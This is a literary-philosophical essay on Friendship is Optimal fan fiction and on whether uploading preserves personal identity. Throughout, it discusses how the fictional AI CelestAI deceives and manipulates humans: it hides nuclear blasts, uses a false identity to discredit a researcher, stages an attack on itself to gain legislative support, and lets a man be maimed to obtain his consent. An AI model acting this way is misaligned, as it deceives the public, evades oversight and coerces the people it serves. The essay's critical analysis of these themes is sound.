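According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, about 55,000 humans remain on Earth, and CelestAI expects about 5,000 of them to emigrate or die by the end of the year. Roughly seven billion people were alive when Equestria Online came out, so fewer than one in a hundred thousand is left. Most cities are empty. Seattle comes closest to being an exception, although somebody has set off a ten-kiloton nuclear bomb there. Survivors live by scavenging, and Greg can't find another person without CelestAI's directions.

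Some of these survivors are "blackouts", which seems to mean people who have cut themselves off from CelestAI, and in some cases from everybody else. One is a soldier whom isolation has driven slightly mad. The soldier works out from Greg's posture in his driver's license photograph that he was in the military but not in a front-line role, and decides that he is no immediate threat. The soldier then walks twenty-one feet away, tosses Greg a loaded gun and charges at him with a knife to see who survives. (CelestAI sends Greg to kill a dangerous blackout, probably this one, and Greg is furious about it.) Other blackouts live together in a building that is about to collapse, and most of them ignore the creaking until Greg persuades them to get out.

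Greg's main job is to reach people who have finally decided to upload but can't get to an Experience center by themselves. CelestAI tells him where they are and where to find food and equipment, which she sometimes learns from the memories of people who have uploaded. She also controls the power and water supplies to make his life easier. The first man he rescues, Peter Combs, has nearly drunk himself to death, and Greg saves him by making him vomit. CelestAI also spreads a legend about Greg as "The Man in White", hoping it will inspire blackouts to come in.

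### "Out here, I can still matter"

Greg explains his refusal to emigrate by saying, "Out here, I can still matter." He calls Equestria a bubble and an amusement park, and says that it is all a show and nothing he did there would matter.

Greg could believe everything CelestAI promises about health, long life and surroundings that suit him, and still refuse. Death in Equestria means only a trip to the hospital, so nobody there needs a man like Greg to rescue them. CelestAI could stage an emergency for him, but he wants to help people who are really in danger.

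In the third chapter, Greg meets Keith, a former investment banker who believes that burning all the money he can find will help the economy recover. Keith ties Greg to a pile of cash and sets it on fire. Keith's young daughter partly frees Greg, but she and Keith both die in the fire despite Greg's attempts to save them. Afterwards, Greg has to tell a survivor named Jane that the rest of her family is dead. He tells her who started the fire but spares her the details of how they burned. On Earth, no hospital visit can undo any of this, and that is what Greg means by mattering.

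One reply is that people can matter to each other without anyone being in mortal danger. Greg's parents have already emigrated to Equestria, and CelestAI tells him that they ask her every day how much longer he will stay away. He doubts it, but if it is true, his arrival would matter more to them than almost anything he could do for strangers.

Another is that CelestAI arranges much of Greg's life outside. She chooses his missions, gives him directions and supplies, and manages his reputation. On long drives she makes up trivia questions for him at the right level of difficulty. Greg notices the resemblance to a game, and at one point asks her whether a secondary objective would count as a side-quest in Equestria Online. He values being needed, and she has supplied him with a steady run of people who need him, much as she would if she were designing his shard. But she didn't create these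 people to please him, and they would be in trouble whether or not he came. I think that difference is large enough that most of his objection still holds.

### Somebody has to fetch them

Greg also stays because people will die if he doesn't. In chapter 9 he carries a little girl named Lydia, who is close to death, while a pack of feral dogs hunts them. She takes him for an angel. If he had emigrated a year earlier, someone else would have had to get her out, and very few people are left.

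Greg can consistently refuse to upload and still spend his days delivering people to a place he calls an amusement park, just as a paramedic can take people to a hospital without wanting to live there. Most of the people he escorts have asked to go, and several would die within hours if they stayed. His work seems odder when he suggests, as he sometimes does, that uploading kills them, which a contributor to TV Tropes also argues.

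But this reason lasts only as long as the job does. Early on, CelestAI hints that she is developing a replacement for the humans who act for her, but Greg misses the hint. The replacement turns out to be robotic ponies. Eventually she tells him that he is no longer useful and refuses to give him any more missions. He breaks down and tries to drink away his grief.

His despair suggests that he needed to be the one helping the remaining survivors. If he had only wanted them to get help, he should have been relieved, since the robots don't bleed and will presumably keep fetching them. CelestAI later tells him he has a martyr complex, which fits with his attempt to rescue his own would-be murderer from a fire.

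This doesn't make his reason a bad one. Plenty of nurses would be miserable if a machine took over their ward, however well the patients did, and nobody would say they didn't care about patients. But it leaves him very vulnerable, because he has based his refusal on work that only CelestAI can give him, and she can end it whenever she likes.

### Working for someone he doesn't trust

Greg at times dismisses CelestAI as a machine that only acts as if it cares. When she shows him his parents, he assumes the scene is fake. He also dislikes her euphemisms and asks her to be blunter. She agrees only because she has calculated that bluntness will work better on him, explaining that he values it "more than I had originally calculated".

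Greg has better grounds for distrusting CelestAI than her manner. He learns from another survivor that several small nuclear weapons went off around the world and that CelestAI, who controlled the media, hid this from the public to prevent a panic. Greg lived through those years without knowing about the explosions. Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* will also recognize abilities of hers that he never takes into account.

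Greg is right about how CelestAI will treat him and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about how comfortable he would be in Equestria. She puts him in mortal danger more than once, but she keeps her promises about life inside. So he turns down the offer she is fairly honest about and keeps accepting missions she is less honest about. If he distrusted her consistently, he would have stopped answering the PonyPad, as the blackouts seem to have done, but then he couldn't have found anyone to save.

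### The general who was done

In Seattle, CelestAI sends Greg to find General Hugo Pelwicz, who has lost far more to her than Greg has. Before society collapsed, she installed an Experience center inside one of Hugo's military bunkers and persuaded his men to upload while he watched. He was enraged and for a time considered her his great enemy, but he has since got over it. He won't let Greg call him "sir", because he isn't a general any more, and when a sniper blows off his hand he barely makes a fuss.

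The Neo-Luddites, who are violently opposed to CelestAI, capture both men and plan to shoot them in the open, in view of her satellites. They also plan to torture Hugo for information about the remaining military equipment, but he tells them because he no longer cares who knows. They beat him anyway. Greg gets the two of them out by holding the leader's young son in front of his own head and chest. He is bluffing about being willing to hurt the boy, and lets him go unharmed as he promised.

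Hugo still fights hard to stay alive, and he can disarm and kill men much younger than himself, but he has given up any wish to win. He tells Greg that he was once like him and understands why Greg is doing this, but "it won't keep you going forever."

CelestAI takes away what Hugo and Greg each live for without touching either man. She took the soldiers Hugo led against her, and she takes away the rescue work Greg does for her. Hugo's indifference gives him one advantage, since she has no work left to take from him. But his example would show someone considering emigration only that a person can survive losing every reason to refuse, not why anyone would want to.

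### How CelestAI wears Greg down

For most of the book, CelestAI can let Greg say no without setting back her plans. As TV Tropes points out, almost every mission benefits her either way, because Greg may emigrate at the end of it and, if he doesn't, he has probably helped her persuade someone else. If he keeps bringing in other people, he is more useful to her outside than in, at least for a while. This may be why she has stopped urging him to emigrate by the time the story begins.

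CelestAI also berates and threatens Greg, but he answers that after what he has seen and done in war, she has nothing left to threaten him with. On another occasion she refuses to upload a child unless Greg uploads too. He holds out, and she backs down. This is his clearest victory over her, and it probably works because her threat was as empty as his own threat against the Neo-Luddite's son. A dead child has no values for CelestAI to satisfy, so carrying out the threat would have defeated her purpose. Greg, who is extremely stubborn, only had to hold out longer than she did.

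Once the robotic ponies are ready, she no longer gains much by keeping him alive on Earth. She uses one of his rescue missions to try to infect him with a deadly strain of influenza, so that he will have to upload or die. He doesn't catch it. One of her plans, presumably this one, depends on pure luck and fails, but she already has another prepared.

That plan involves Hanna, now Princess Luna. CelestAI could have operated a fake Luna herself, but that would have meant lying to Greg directly, so she creates a modified version of Luna, who helps him. Luna gives him a technical explanation of how she can talk to him, none of which he understands. TV Tropes describes CelestAI and Luna as playing good cop and bad cop.

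Greg then accepts one last mission, despite repeated warnings that it will kill him. He has lost his work and is willing to die for somebody else, so the warnings may have sounded like what he was waiting for. CelestAI lets an explosion catch him. It takes off an arm and part of a leg and shreds one of his eyes, and even then he tries to save himself. As he bleeds, a robot in the form of the cartoon's Fluttershy comes to him and offers him a last chance to upload. Defoloce ends chapter 10 there and doesn't reveal until chapter 12 that Greg said yes.

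CelestAI wants to keep Greg for hundreds of millions of years, but she risks little by letting him come close to death now. He would have died eventually anyway, and if he never agreed, she would have lost him then. She risks only his remaining years on Earth, which matter little by her own standards. In return, she can ask for his consent when he has the strongest possible reason to give it, with a robot standing by to act on it at once. She would have no such opportunity if he had a heart attack on an empty road at sixty.

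### What the yes is worth

CelestAI tells Greg, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent." She needs him to agree, but he doesn't have to mean it in the usual sense. According to TV Tropes, when Lars complained that arranging events to force a person's hand was no different from coercing them, she relied on her programmed definition of coercion.

Greg's case is in some ways worse than Lars's. CelestAI changed what Lars wanted until he sincerely asked to enjoy being a pony, but she doesn't seem to change Greg's opinion of Equestria at all before he agrees. She puts him in a position where he will die if he refuses, and he accepts the same offer he has always turned down.

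Consent given in desperation can still be real. A man bleeding to death after a car crash can consent to surgery even though his only alternative is to die, and it would be cruel to operate only on patients who had time to think it over. Greg's consent is spoiled because CelestAI let his emergency happen in order to get it, like a surgeon who lets a crash happen to get a patient. She would presumably answer that she didn't make him go, that he had plenty of warning, and that he could have told the robot no. All of this is true, but a rule based only on his final words leaves out her part in the emergency.

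Greg could also say yes without deciding that his reasons for refusing had been wrong. He wanted to stay where he could matter and save people, and as he lay in the wreckage he was about to lose the chance to do either. Even distrust isn't much of a reason to turn down help when the alternative is certain death. He had always argued for staying alive on Earth, and CelestAI defeated that argument by taking the option away.

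Greg had already helped CelestAI do much the same thing to somebody else. In chapter 8 she sends him to fetch Red Pearl, an escaped convict once jailed for attempted murder, who has filled a college campus with traps. He knows her only by her pony name. CelestAI has aroused Red Pearl's interest in Greg by sending her a nearly naked photograph of him and creating a pony version of him for her own pony to kiss. Red Pearl makes him dance for her, puts him through humiliating challenges and has him thrown out of a window when he gets a question wrong. When he reaches her, he immediately shoots her, leaving a wound that will kill her but slowly enough that she still has time to upload. CelestAI then tries to talk her into going with him to an Experience center. Red Pearl feels betrayed that Greg and CelestAI were working together.

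Greg has a much better excuse than CelestAI, because Red Pearl is planning to murder him as soon as he comes closer. But the bargain he and CelestAI offer Red Pearl is the same one the robotic Fluttershy later offers him. The episode also shows how useful a human helper is to CelestAI. Whatever her programming forbids her to do directly, she can still send an armed man into a room with someone who wants to kill him.

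### Breakfast

Greg wakes on a tropical beach as a winged pony. He can move his new body straight away, but he flies badly until he stops thinking about it and lets his new instincts take over. Then he eats his first decent breakfast in years and bursts into tears. He has kept up a stoic front for most of the book, and Defoloce waits until this scene to show how much those years hurt him.

The scene helps CelestAI's case, because someone who cries over breakfast has given up a lot for his principles and may have stopped noticing how much. But it helps less than it seems to. Greg's objection was that nothing he did in Equestria would matter, not that he would be uncomfortable there, and a good meal doesn't answer that. CelestAI also had satellites, robots and control of the power supply, so she could presumably have fed him well on Earth without uploading him.

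In a private conversation, which she makes sound like sex to anyone listening, she admits how far she went to get Greg to Equestria. She also disputes his claim that he isn't afraid of her, and the conversation makes clear that at some level he is. A week earlier, he could have acted on even a partial confession, but she can be frank now because his distrust can no longer keep him out. The confession may even help him settle in, since he values bluntness.

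### The last man on Earth

In Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal*, the last man on Earth refuses to the end, and his death doesn't trouble CelestAI much. TV Tropes says persuading him is almost the only thing she can't do.

The last man is hard to reconcile with Greg, because if CelestAI would let Greg lose two limbs to get him into Equestria, she should have been willing to do the same to the last man. Perhaps Defoloce's CelestAI is more ruthless than Iceman's. But a brush with death works only on someone who would rather be a pony than die. Greg's no meant "not yet", whether or not he knew it. The last man may have meant "never", and if CelestAI could tell, she had nothing to gain by bringing him closer to death.

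Other characters refuse less. The Horizonverse's Silver Star, who already lives in Equestria, refuses only an alteration to his mind, and even that refusal apparently doesn't last. Refusing is safer inside Equestria than outside, since nobody there bleeds to death, but CelestAI can also wait much longer for someone to agree. Greg held out for years and Silver perhaps for centuries, but only the last man was still refusing when he died.

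Whatever his own values, his refusal also seems to have prolonged the life of every animal left on Earth. CelestAI begins to consume the planet shortly after he dies. She presumably waited because he needed somewhere to live and she couldn't upload him without his agreement. Greg couldn't have made that difference by himself, because some 55,000 other people were still alive, and even the last man could only delay the end for as long as he lived.

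## Stopping CelestAI by law, force or research

Refusing to upload protects only the person who refuses, and not very well. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, where fans work out the story's nastier implications, argues that CelestAI has every reason to go on asking forever. A refuser can die, give in, or put up with her permanently and never slip, since even a yes shouted in anger counts as consent. Meanwhile, everyone else keeps uploading. Some characters therefore decide that somebody has to stop CelestAI, or at least limit her.

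### Ryan Szilard investigates

The best time to stop CelestAI would be before the public knows she exists, which is about when Skyros's *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (2015) begins. The Latin means "the truth will set you free". Ryan Szilard, an AI researcher, worries that Hofvarpnir is working on an artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any kind of thinking a person can. He shares his surname with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, helped persuade the American government to build an atomic bomb, and later tried to stop it from using the bomb on Japan.

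Ryan's suspicion is correct and he has the training to follow it up. He is also depressed. His wife Amy, another AI researcher, is dead, and he blames himself. Readers who discussed the finished story described a cloak-and-dagger plot in which he gets involved with the government and takes part in a fake interview. (One of them would have preferred a break-in.)

But Ryan is helping CelestAI without knowing it. She deals with him under a false identity and uses him to track down other AIs. When he starts to work this out, she gets him fired and destroys his credibility so that nobody will believe him if he exposes her. One reader compared this to the way secret police discredit people to avoid creating martyrs. The false identity is a bigger lie than Iceman's CelestAI usually risks, but it does her little harm while hardly anyone knows there is an AI to distrust.

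Ryan's plan to protect the world from CelestAI, the AI at Hofvarpnir, fails because the skills that led him to suspect Hofvarpnir are the ones she needs to find her rivals. He ends up protecting her from them. His work may still have done some good, since one rival AI in Iceman's story was about to release a plague, and it was better for everyone that CelestAI found it.

Losing his job brings Ryan close to suicide. One reader thought CelestAI had gone further than she needed to, since she could have appeared on his computer and pleaded her case. She offers to bring Amy back, and he readily agrees and uploads. The same reader believed CelestAI knew from the start that Amy's return wouldn't satisfy Ryan in the long run, but that it would get him into Equestria while he was vulnerable and keep him out of her way. She deals with rival programmers in much the same way in Iceman's story.

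By the twelfth and last chapter, Ryan is a winged pony called Mistral. He, his wife Pear Blossom and her brother Cherry have built the largest airship in Equestria, and they are about to set off with a crew to explore the lands beyond its borders. Amy is now a unicorn called Crystal Seed, and still a researcher. At her request, CelestAI has expanded her working memory, so she can hold about seventy items in mind at once instead of about seven. She now talks almost entirely to minds like her own, and Mistral has said what is probably his last goodbye to her.

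Crystal Seed studies how space in Equestria corresponds to space in the old world. She thinks the work could help prove that CelestAI isn't running inside somebody else's simulation, which CelestAI would need to know before she starts rebuilding the universe. Crystal does this research for CelestAI, and the other of the two AI researchers has given up research. CelestAI may not need the help. She only smiles when Crystal explains her theory, and Crystal suspects she has already thought about the subject a fair bit.

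Skyros opens this chapter with a passage from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who calls man a story-telling animal. According to MacIntyre, a person can decide what to do only after answering the question: "Of what story or stories do I find myself a part?" Ryan answered it wrongly, because he thought he was the investigator in a thriller about a secret AI, and acted like it, when he was a minor character in CelestAI's plan. On the airship dock, Princess Luna tells him he could still turn back and join Crystal's research. He answers that as a human he found out a lot about the world but was ignorant about himself and other people. As he says it, he feels he is closing the plot of his old life and entering one that takes place only in Equestria.

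The passage fits Mistral almost too well, but MacIntyre was thinking of the roles people inherit from their families, cities and traditions, which have no single author. CelestAI is the sole author of Mistral's new story, and she wanted him out of the way. Ryan lost his career over the truth about Hofvarpnir, but he is happy learning the truth about himself in a place where he is no threat to her. One reader found it disturbing that characters in these stories can never tell whether their thoughts are still their own.

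*Veritas Vos Liberabit* is fairly weak evidence that investigating CelestAI was hopeless, because Skyros largely drops the question once Ryan uploads. A reader whom others called pja complained that the early chapters introduce ideas that the story never develops. Skyros agreed that the story moved too fast and that its conflicts weren't cohesive enough, and blamed inexperience with long fiction.

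### What happened in Topeka

A government might have a better chance of stopping CelestAI than one depressed researcher. CelestAI needs Experience centers where people can walk in and upload, and a legislature could ban the centers or restrict who may use them. But in Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, CelestAI wins support for a bill called the PON-E Act by arranging an attack on herself.

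Greg mentions "the Topeka Incident" in *Always Say No*, and the story's TV Tropes page explains the reference. CelestAI leaks the location of one of her older server farms to an anti-AI group, expecting the group to destroy it, which it does. The attack appears to kill a huge number of uploaded people, and the outrage brings CelestAI political support for the Act. The hardware at the site is also only two or three years ahead of human designs, so people who learn what was there will think she is less advanced and less frightening than she is.

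TV Tropes doesn't explain what the Act would do. Public grief over the dead would most help a bill that treated uploaded ponies as people, so the Act may have concerned their legal standing or the right to become an uploaded pony.

The death toll was probably false. TV Tropes calls it "supposedly massive", and CelestAI had no reason to leave minds she valued on machines she expected to lose. She could have moved them beforehand, and nobody else could have checked. She might not even have had to lie, because if she had announced only how many ponies lived in Topeka, people would have assumed that they had died.

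The attackers succeeded by their own standards, since they found a target and destroyed it. They didn't know who had told them where it was or how little its loss would matter to CelestAI. They also made things much harder for anyone trying to limit CelestAI peacefully, who would now have to explain that they had nothing to do with an apparent massacre.

A law against CelestAI would need support from voters, many of whom own a PonyPad and talk to her every day. She can tailor her case to each of them. Once she is powerful enough to put an Experience center inside General Hugo Pelwicz's bunker, it's hard to see who in the government would enforce a ban.

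### The Neo-Luddites

By the time Greg is driving around rescuing people, no working government is left to appeal to. The Neo-Luddites, named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, are still fighting. A man called Blevins leads them in Seattle. They have a sniper good enough to unnerve Greg and, if Hugo is right, spies in many of the city's survivor groups. They hate Hugo nearly as much as they hate CelestAI.

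Nobody knows who set off the nuclear bomb in Seattle. Some people think the Neo-Luddites wanted to make a dramatic statement, and others think the government did it to blame somebody else. Greg guesses that the Neo-Luddites were making a last attempt to destroy CelestAI. He reasons that this fits what they did in Topeka and that the logic behind it is "really dumb". He doesn't know that CelestAI gave away the Topeka site, so part of his evidence about the Neo-Luddites comes from an attack she set up.

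Several countries had launched nuclear missiles as society collapsed, but CelestAI took control of them, diverted them and kept all but a few small warheads from exploding. People heard all about Topeka, which won her sympathy, but not about those few explosions, since the news might have caused a panic.

Bombing a building full of CelestAI's computers also does nothing about the millions of people she has already persuaded, and she has other buildings. The TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal* attributes most of her power to her knowledge of psychology and the speed at which she thinks, with some help from implausibly advanced technology.

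The Neo-Luddites can hurt CelestAI more by killing people, because she can never satisfy the values of anyone who dies on Earth without uploading. Shooting Greg and Hugo, as they planned to, would have hurt her more than losing an old server farm. But this is a terrible way to defend humanity, and it probably drives survivors towards her, since a family in Seattle that fears snipers and spies has one more reason to look for an Experience center.

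The Neo-Luddites are less obviously CelestAI's tools than Ryan or the attackers in Topeka. She sent Greg into Seattle and invented the legend of the Man in White that made him worth executing, but nothing suggests she wanted them to catch him. They seem to be a nuisance that sometimes benefits her.

### Did her opponents have to fail?

Iceman's ending rules out a final victory over CelestAI. In the comments on Chatoyance's story, he explained that he most wanted other authors' versions of her to follow her programming to its logical conclusion. She wants everybody to upload and is far cleverer than her opponents, so she will naturally use them when she can. If she needed a martyrdom, for example, it would be strange for her to ignore a group that was eager to blow something up.

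But the rules don't require every attack on CelestAI to help her. Defoloce lets her make mistakes with Greg, and lets him win their standoff over uploading a child. Greg wanted her to upload the child, but this is still probably the clearest case in these stories of somebody opposing CelestAI and getting what he wanted.

Authors can also choose how powerful CelestAI is when the story begins. After finishing *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, Skyros considered writing another story set when people had PonyPads but couldn't yet upload, because constraints would make it more interesting. Pja had liked the early chapters of *Veritas Vos Liberabit* for a similar reason, as CelestAI was too new to simply get Ryan to upload. In that period, an investigator could delay her by a year, or a legislature could force her to give people a month to reconsider, without ruling out Iceman's ending. Even a successful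 delay could do harm, because many people who would otherwise have uploaded might die during that year.

Authors have good reasons to let her win anyway. Skyros found it "really, really fun to write" a superintelligent character who is almost, but not quite, entirely benevolent. Readers enjoy her schemes too. One liked knowing before Ryan did that he was a pawn, and another approvingly called CelestAI a "master manipulator". The Topeka plan works only if the group takes the bait and the public blames the attackers rather than the machine that was holding all those people in one badly guarded building. A cleverer AI could predict these reactions better than a human, but in the story they happen because Eakin decided they would.

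Hofvarpnir once shut down Loki, an AI Hanna had built for the studio's earlier game. Hanna also limited CelestAI more effectively than anyone who came later. Because of her consent rule, the last man on Earth died human. She could write that rule because CelestAI could not yet talk her out of it.

Hanna might have known what other rules to add, but she now lives in Equestria as Princess Luna. By the end of Iceman's story, one of her strongest values is not having made a terrible mistake, and TV Tropes notes that CelestAI can satisfy that value too. If anyone else in Equestria worries about what is happening outside, CelestAI can show them something reassuring.

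## Does the person survive the scan?

Hanna's consent rule protected the last man on Earth because refusing kept him alive. It protects someone like Síofra less, because she might say yes, and then she needs the pony who wakes up in Equestria to be her. If CelestAI kills her and makes a contented pony with her memories, somebody else gets the health and long life that CelestAI promised Síofra.

### What CelestAI does to a brain

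CelestAI needs the person's consent before she reads the brain, and she alters the mind during the process to suit a pony's body. The TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal* treats the human body as something the person gives up to make the transfer permanent. Greg consents while he is bleeding to death in the wreckage, and his next experience is waking up on a beach.

Staying awake throughout the scan wouldn't tell a person whether they had survived it, and a painless scan is no safer than a painful one. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who thinks uploading is just a way of dying, points out that a bomb can destroy a brain faster than its nerves can carry a signal, so the victim dies without noticing anything.

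Gubrud also distrusts the vocabulary. Enthusiasts talk about "transferring" or "migrating" a mind, as if it were a computer file. When a computer moves a file to another disk, it writes a copy and then erases the original. Nobody minds, because one copy of a file is as good as another. The stories' word "emigration" has the same problem, since an emigrant by definition survives the journey.

### Four answers

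Suppose CelestAI scans Síofra's brain and destroys it, and a pony wakes with Síofra's memories.

On Gubrud's view, Síofra is dead. He thinks a person is a single body that lasts from birth to death, and that no deeper fact makes someone the same person over time. When a reader asked why we don't turn into different people as our cells replace their proteins, he replied that we do change as our molecules come and go, but we still live one continuous life. Síofra's life is not continuous with the pony's in this way. Some philosophers think only the brain matters, so she could survive a brain transplant into another body, but CelestAI destroys the brain too.

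The philosopher Derek Parfit came close to the opposite conclusion in his book *Reasons and Persons*. He focused on psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief. A person on one day is strongly connected to a person on the next if they share at least half as many of these connections as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose life she has mostly forgotten. The pony remembers Síofra's life and has her plans, so she is psychologically continuous with Síofra. *Downloading Hauskeller*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, discusses the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's doubts about uploading. A commenter on the post concluded from Parfit that leaving behind someone with exactly his memories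 and patterns of thought would be to continue "in all respects that matter".

The roboticist Hans Moravec had a similar view, which he called pattern-identity. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved", he wrote, and dismissed the rest as "mere jelly". In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he also described a way of uploading meant to be easier to accept. A robot surgeon studies a few of the patient's neurons until a computer can predict exactly when they will fire. The computer then takes over their job, and the rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. The patient is awake the whole time and, according to Moravec, never loses their train of thought. The philosopher David Chalmers has also argued that a person could survive having their brain replaced gradually.

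This doesn't apply directly to Síofra, because CelestAI doesn't replace her brain gradually. It helps her only if a slow replacement and a quick scan are equivalent.

The last answer is that the pony is only a copy. Gubrud compares uploading to reproducing an Old Master's painting as a pattern of ink dots. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins agrees that uploading wouldn't preserve anyone's identity, although he has said he "would love to be uploaded". He is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. Both men accuse believers in uploading of assuming a soul without admitting it. They argue that if a mind is something a brain does, there is nothing separate for a machine to transfer. Believers can reply that a novel isn't a soul either, yet *Ulysses* is the same book on paper and on a screen. Hauskeller answers that people are less like the book than like its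 readers, since two people reading *Ulysses* at once don't become one person.

Gubrud holds both the first and last of these views, but one doesn't require the other. Someone might think a scan only makes a copy and still trust Moravec's surgeon, because the surgeon never interrupts what the brain is doing.

### If the old Síofra wakes up too

Suppose the scan does no damage. The pony wakes in Equestria, while Síofra sits up in the chair at the Experience center and asks when the scan will start.

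On Gubrud's view, the woman in the chair is Síofra and the pony is somebody new. The case is much harder for anyone who thinks memory makes someone the same person, because the woman and the pony remember Síofra's childhood equally well. They can't both be her, since they are two different individuals. A believer in psychological continuity can say that continuity makes you the same person only if it doesn't branch, but then whether the pony is Síofra depends on whether CelestAI destroyed a body on the other side of the wall.

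Parfit accepted that this sounds absurd and concluded that identity isn't what we should care about. In his view, if a future person has Síofra's memories and character, she has nearly everything that makes survival worth wanting, whether or not we call that person her. This position is coherent, but it would probably be hard for someone in Síofra's situation to accept.

A commenter at Conscious Entities imagined being asked, just before the anaesthetic, whether the staff should shoot his old body after the scan. He thought that if they let it live, he would have an even chance of waking up there or in the virtual world, and he wondered whether shooting it would guarantee that he woke in the virtual world. The blogger replied that there might be no such odds. Perhaps he would stay in his old body unless someone destroyed it, or perhaps two people would wake with an equal claim to be him,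 or neither would quite be him. The even odds make sense only if some further thing has to end up in one body or the other, and that sounds a lot like the soul that Gubrud complains about.

The blogger was less comfortable with killing the person after the scan than with a scan that destroys the brain as it reads it, which "seems more like a transfer". He admitted he had no strong reason to think the timing should matter so much. This is probably the best argument for the copy view. If shooting Síofra a minute after the scan would be murder, it is hard to see why destroying her brain during the scan would let her survive. A follower of Parfit can use the same comparison to argue that the woman in the chair loses only a minute, since the pony keeps everything from before the scan. But most people in that chair would still object to being killed, and the pony's survival would hardly reassure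 them.

CelestAI's method leaves nobody in the chair to object, so Iceman's readers never see a scene that would probably have turned many of them against emigration.

### If two ponies wake

Suppose instead that CelestAI destroys the brain and runs the scan twice. Nobody is left on Earth with a better claim to be Síofra, and the two ponies start out exactly alike. Gubrud would call them both copies. If survival requires continuity that doesn't branch, neither pony is Síofra, although either would have been if it were the only one. Parfit answers that a double success can't be as bad as death, and this case supports him better than the last one did.

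In *Always Say No*, CelestAI makes a modified Luna who helps Greg. Both Lunas presumably remember being Hanna and running Hofvarpnir. If the modified Luna is Hanna, then Hanna is in two places at once. If she isn't, then having Hanna's memories inside CelestAI's computers isn't enough to be Hanna, and the first Luna needs some other claim to being her. She could argue that she existed before the modified one. But Hanna existed earlier still, in a human body, and CelestAI called the first Luna Hanna anyway.

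Moving Síofra into the machine one neuron at a time, as Moravec's surgeon would, only briefly delays this problem. Once she was software, CelestAI could copy her.

### If CelestAI replaces the neurons one by one

In the last variation CelestAI does what Moravec described. TV Tropes mentions that she has "unrealistic nanobots", so an author could plausibly let her.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the gradual version to pose a dilemma. Nobody thinks that a person with an electronic eye or one artificial neuron has died. So either the fully replaced Síofra is still Síofra, or replacing one particular neuron killed her. Hauskeller accepts that there could be such a neuron. The Conscious Entities blogger offers an alternative in which Síofra becomes a mixture of two people who behave identically, and her part shrinks until it is gone. He compares this to covering a portrait of himself, one row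 of pixels at a time, with a portrait of his evil twin. We can't say when it stops being a picture of him, but by the end it isn't one.

The portrait shows that a gradual change can end in a different thing even if no single step makes the difference, but it doesn't show that this happens to Síofra. The twin was a different man before anyone touched the picture, while the two sides disagree about whether the machine is a different person from Síofra. Gradual change can also leave a thing the same, since a boat is usually still the same boat after its owner replaces every plank over forty years.

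Gubrud's position is hardest to defend here. He accepts that the body replaces its molecules throughout life, so he needs to explain why an artificial neuron ends that life when a new protein doesn't. He could say that a new protein goes into the same living cell, whereas the surgeon throws the cell away. But then survival depends on what the replacement parts are made of, and it isn't obvious why that should matter.

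CelestAI could have chosen this slower method to reassure people, but her programming gives her no obvious reason to prefer it. Her code seems to define "human" by brain structure, and a copy has the right structure. If the pony counts as human and CelestAI satisfies its values, she has done her job, whether or not the woman who sat down in the chair survived.

### A case CelestAI could make to Síofra

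In the blurb for *Caelum Est Conterrens*, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can hope to understand what permanent emigration "really means". Identity is the hardest part to understand. A persuasive argument that she would survive could use Moravec's thought experiment about a surgeon, as follows.

1. If CelestAI replaced one of Síofra's neurons with a device that did the same job, she would still be Síofra.
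2. The same is true of each later replacement, including the last.
3. So a fully replaced Síofra would still be Síofra.
4. Scanning her brain and destroying it produces the same machine that the replacements would have produced.
5. So the pony who wakes after the scan is Síofra.

The first three steps form a valid argument, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If Síofra on Monday is the same person as Síofra on Tuesday, and so on without a break, then the first Síofra is the same person as the last. Anyone who rejects step 3 must reject something in step 2, as Hauskeller does.

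The last two steps don't work, because two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Suppose I replace my boat's planks over forty years, while you burn your boat and build another to the same plans in a weekend. The results may match down to the last nail, but your original boat no longer exists. To fix the argument, CelestAI would have to add that anyone exactly like Síofra is Síofra. But that is what CelestAI set out to prove, and it can't be right as it stands, because two different ponies could both be exactly like Síofra.

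She could fall back on Parfit's view and say that it doesn't matter whether the pony is strictly Síofra, so long as it has her memories and character. This is a better argument, but it changes what she is promising. A woman who has been told "you will live for ever" might want to know that she is being offered something as good as survival, which may not be survival itself.

Síofra could find the mistake in step 5 with a pencil and paper, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who offers it. Her feeling of being convinced is a less useful test. CelestAI presumably tailors her voice to Síofra, and TV Tropes describes CelestAI as close to being able to get almost anyone to agree to upload. If she could convince Síofra as easily with a bad argument as with a good one, Síofra's being convinced is little evidence that the argument is good.

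Asking people who have already emigrated wouldn't help either, even if Síofra knew the messages were honest. Each of those ponies remembers being human and saying yes, and feels like the same person. They would have the same memories and feelings whether the originals had survived or CelestAI had killed every one of them.

### Greg calls it killing and saving

In *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, Greg at times suggests that CelestAI kills people by uploading them. He also believes that he saves people by taking them to her, and he doesn't want to think that his friends and family are dead. The story's TV Tropes page lists this contradiction under "Double Think". If uploading simply kills people, his parents and everyone he has delivered are dead.

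Greg's choices make sense if he is unsure whether people survive the scan. Lydia, the little girl he carries past the feral dogs to the Experience center, will die within hours if he does nothing, so even a small chance that she wakes up as herself is better than none. Greg is healthy and can put off the scan until he is dying too. He agrees to it at the end, when he has nothing left to lose.

He could also share Parfit's view that the person in the chair ends but most of what we value about them continues. That would explain why he can call the scan killing one day and saving the next. It would also make his refusal seem stranger, since he would have much less to fear.

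Neither explanation covers everything he does. Red Pearl isn't dying until he shoots her, and he gives her a wound that leaves her time to upload. If she survives the upload, he has found a brutal way to get a dangerous woman into a hospital. But a man who seriously thought that uploading kills would have to conclude that he had shot her dead and that the trip afterwards made no difference to her. She had been planning to murder him, but that came out only after he had shot her.

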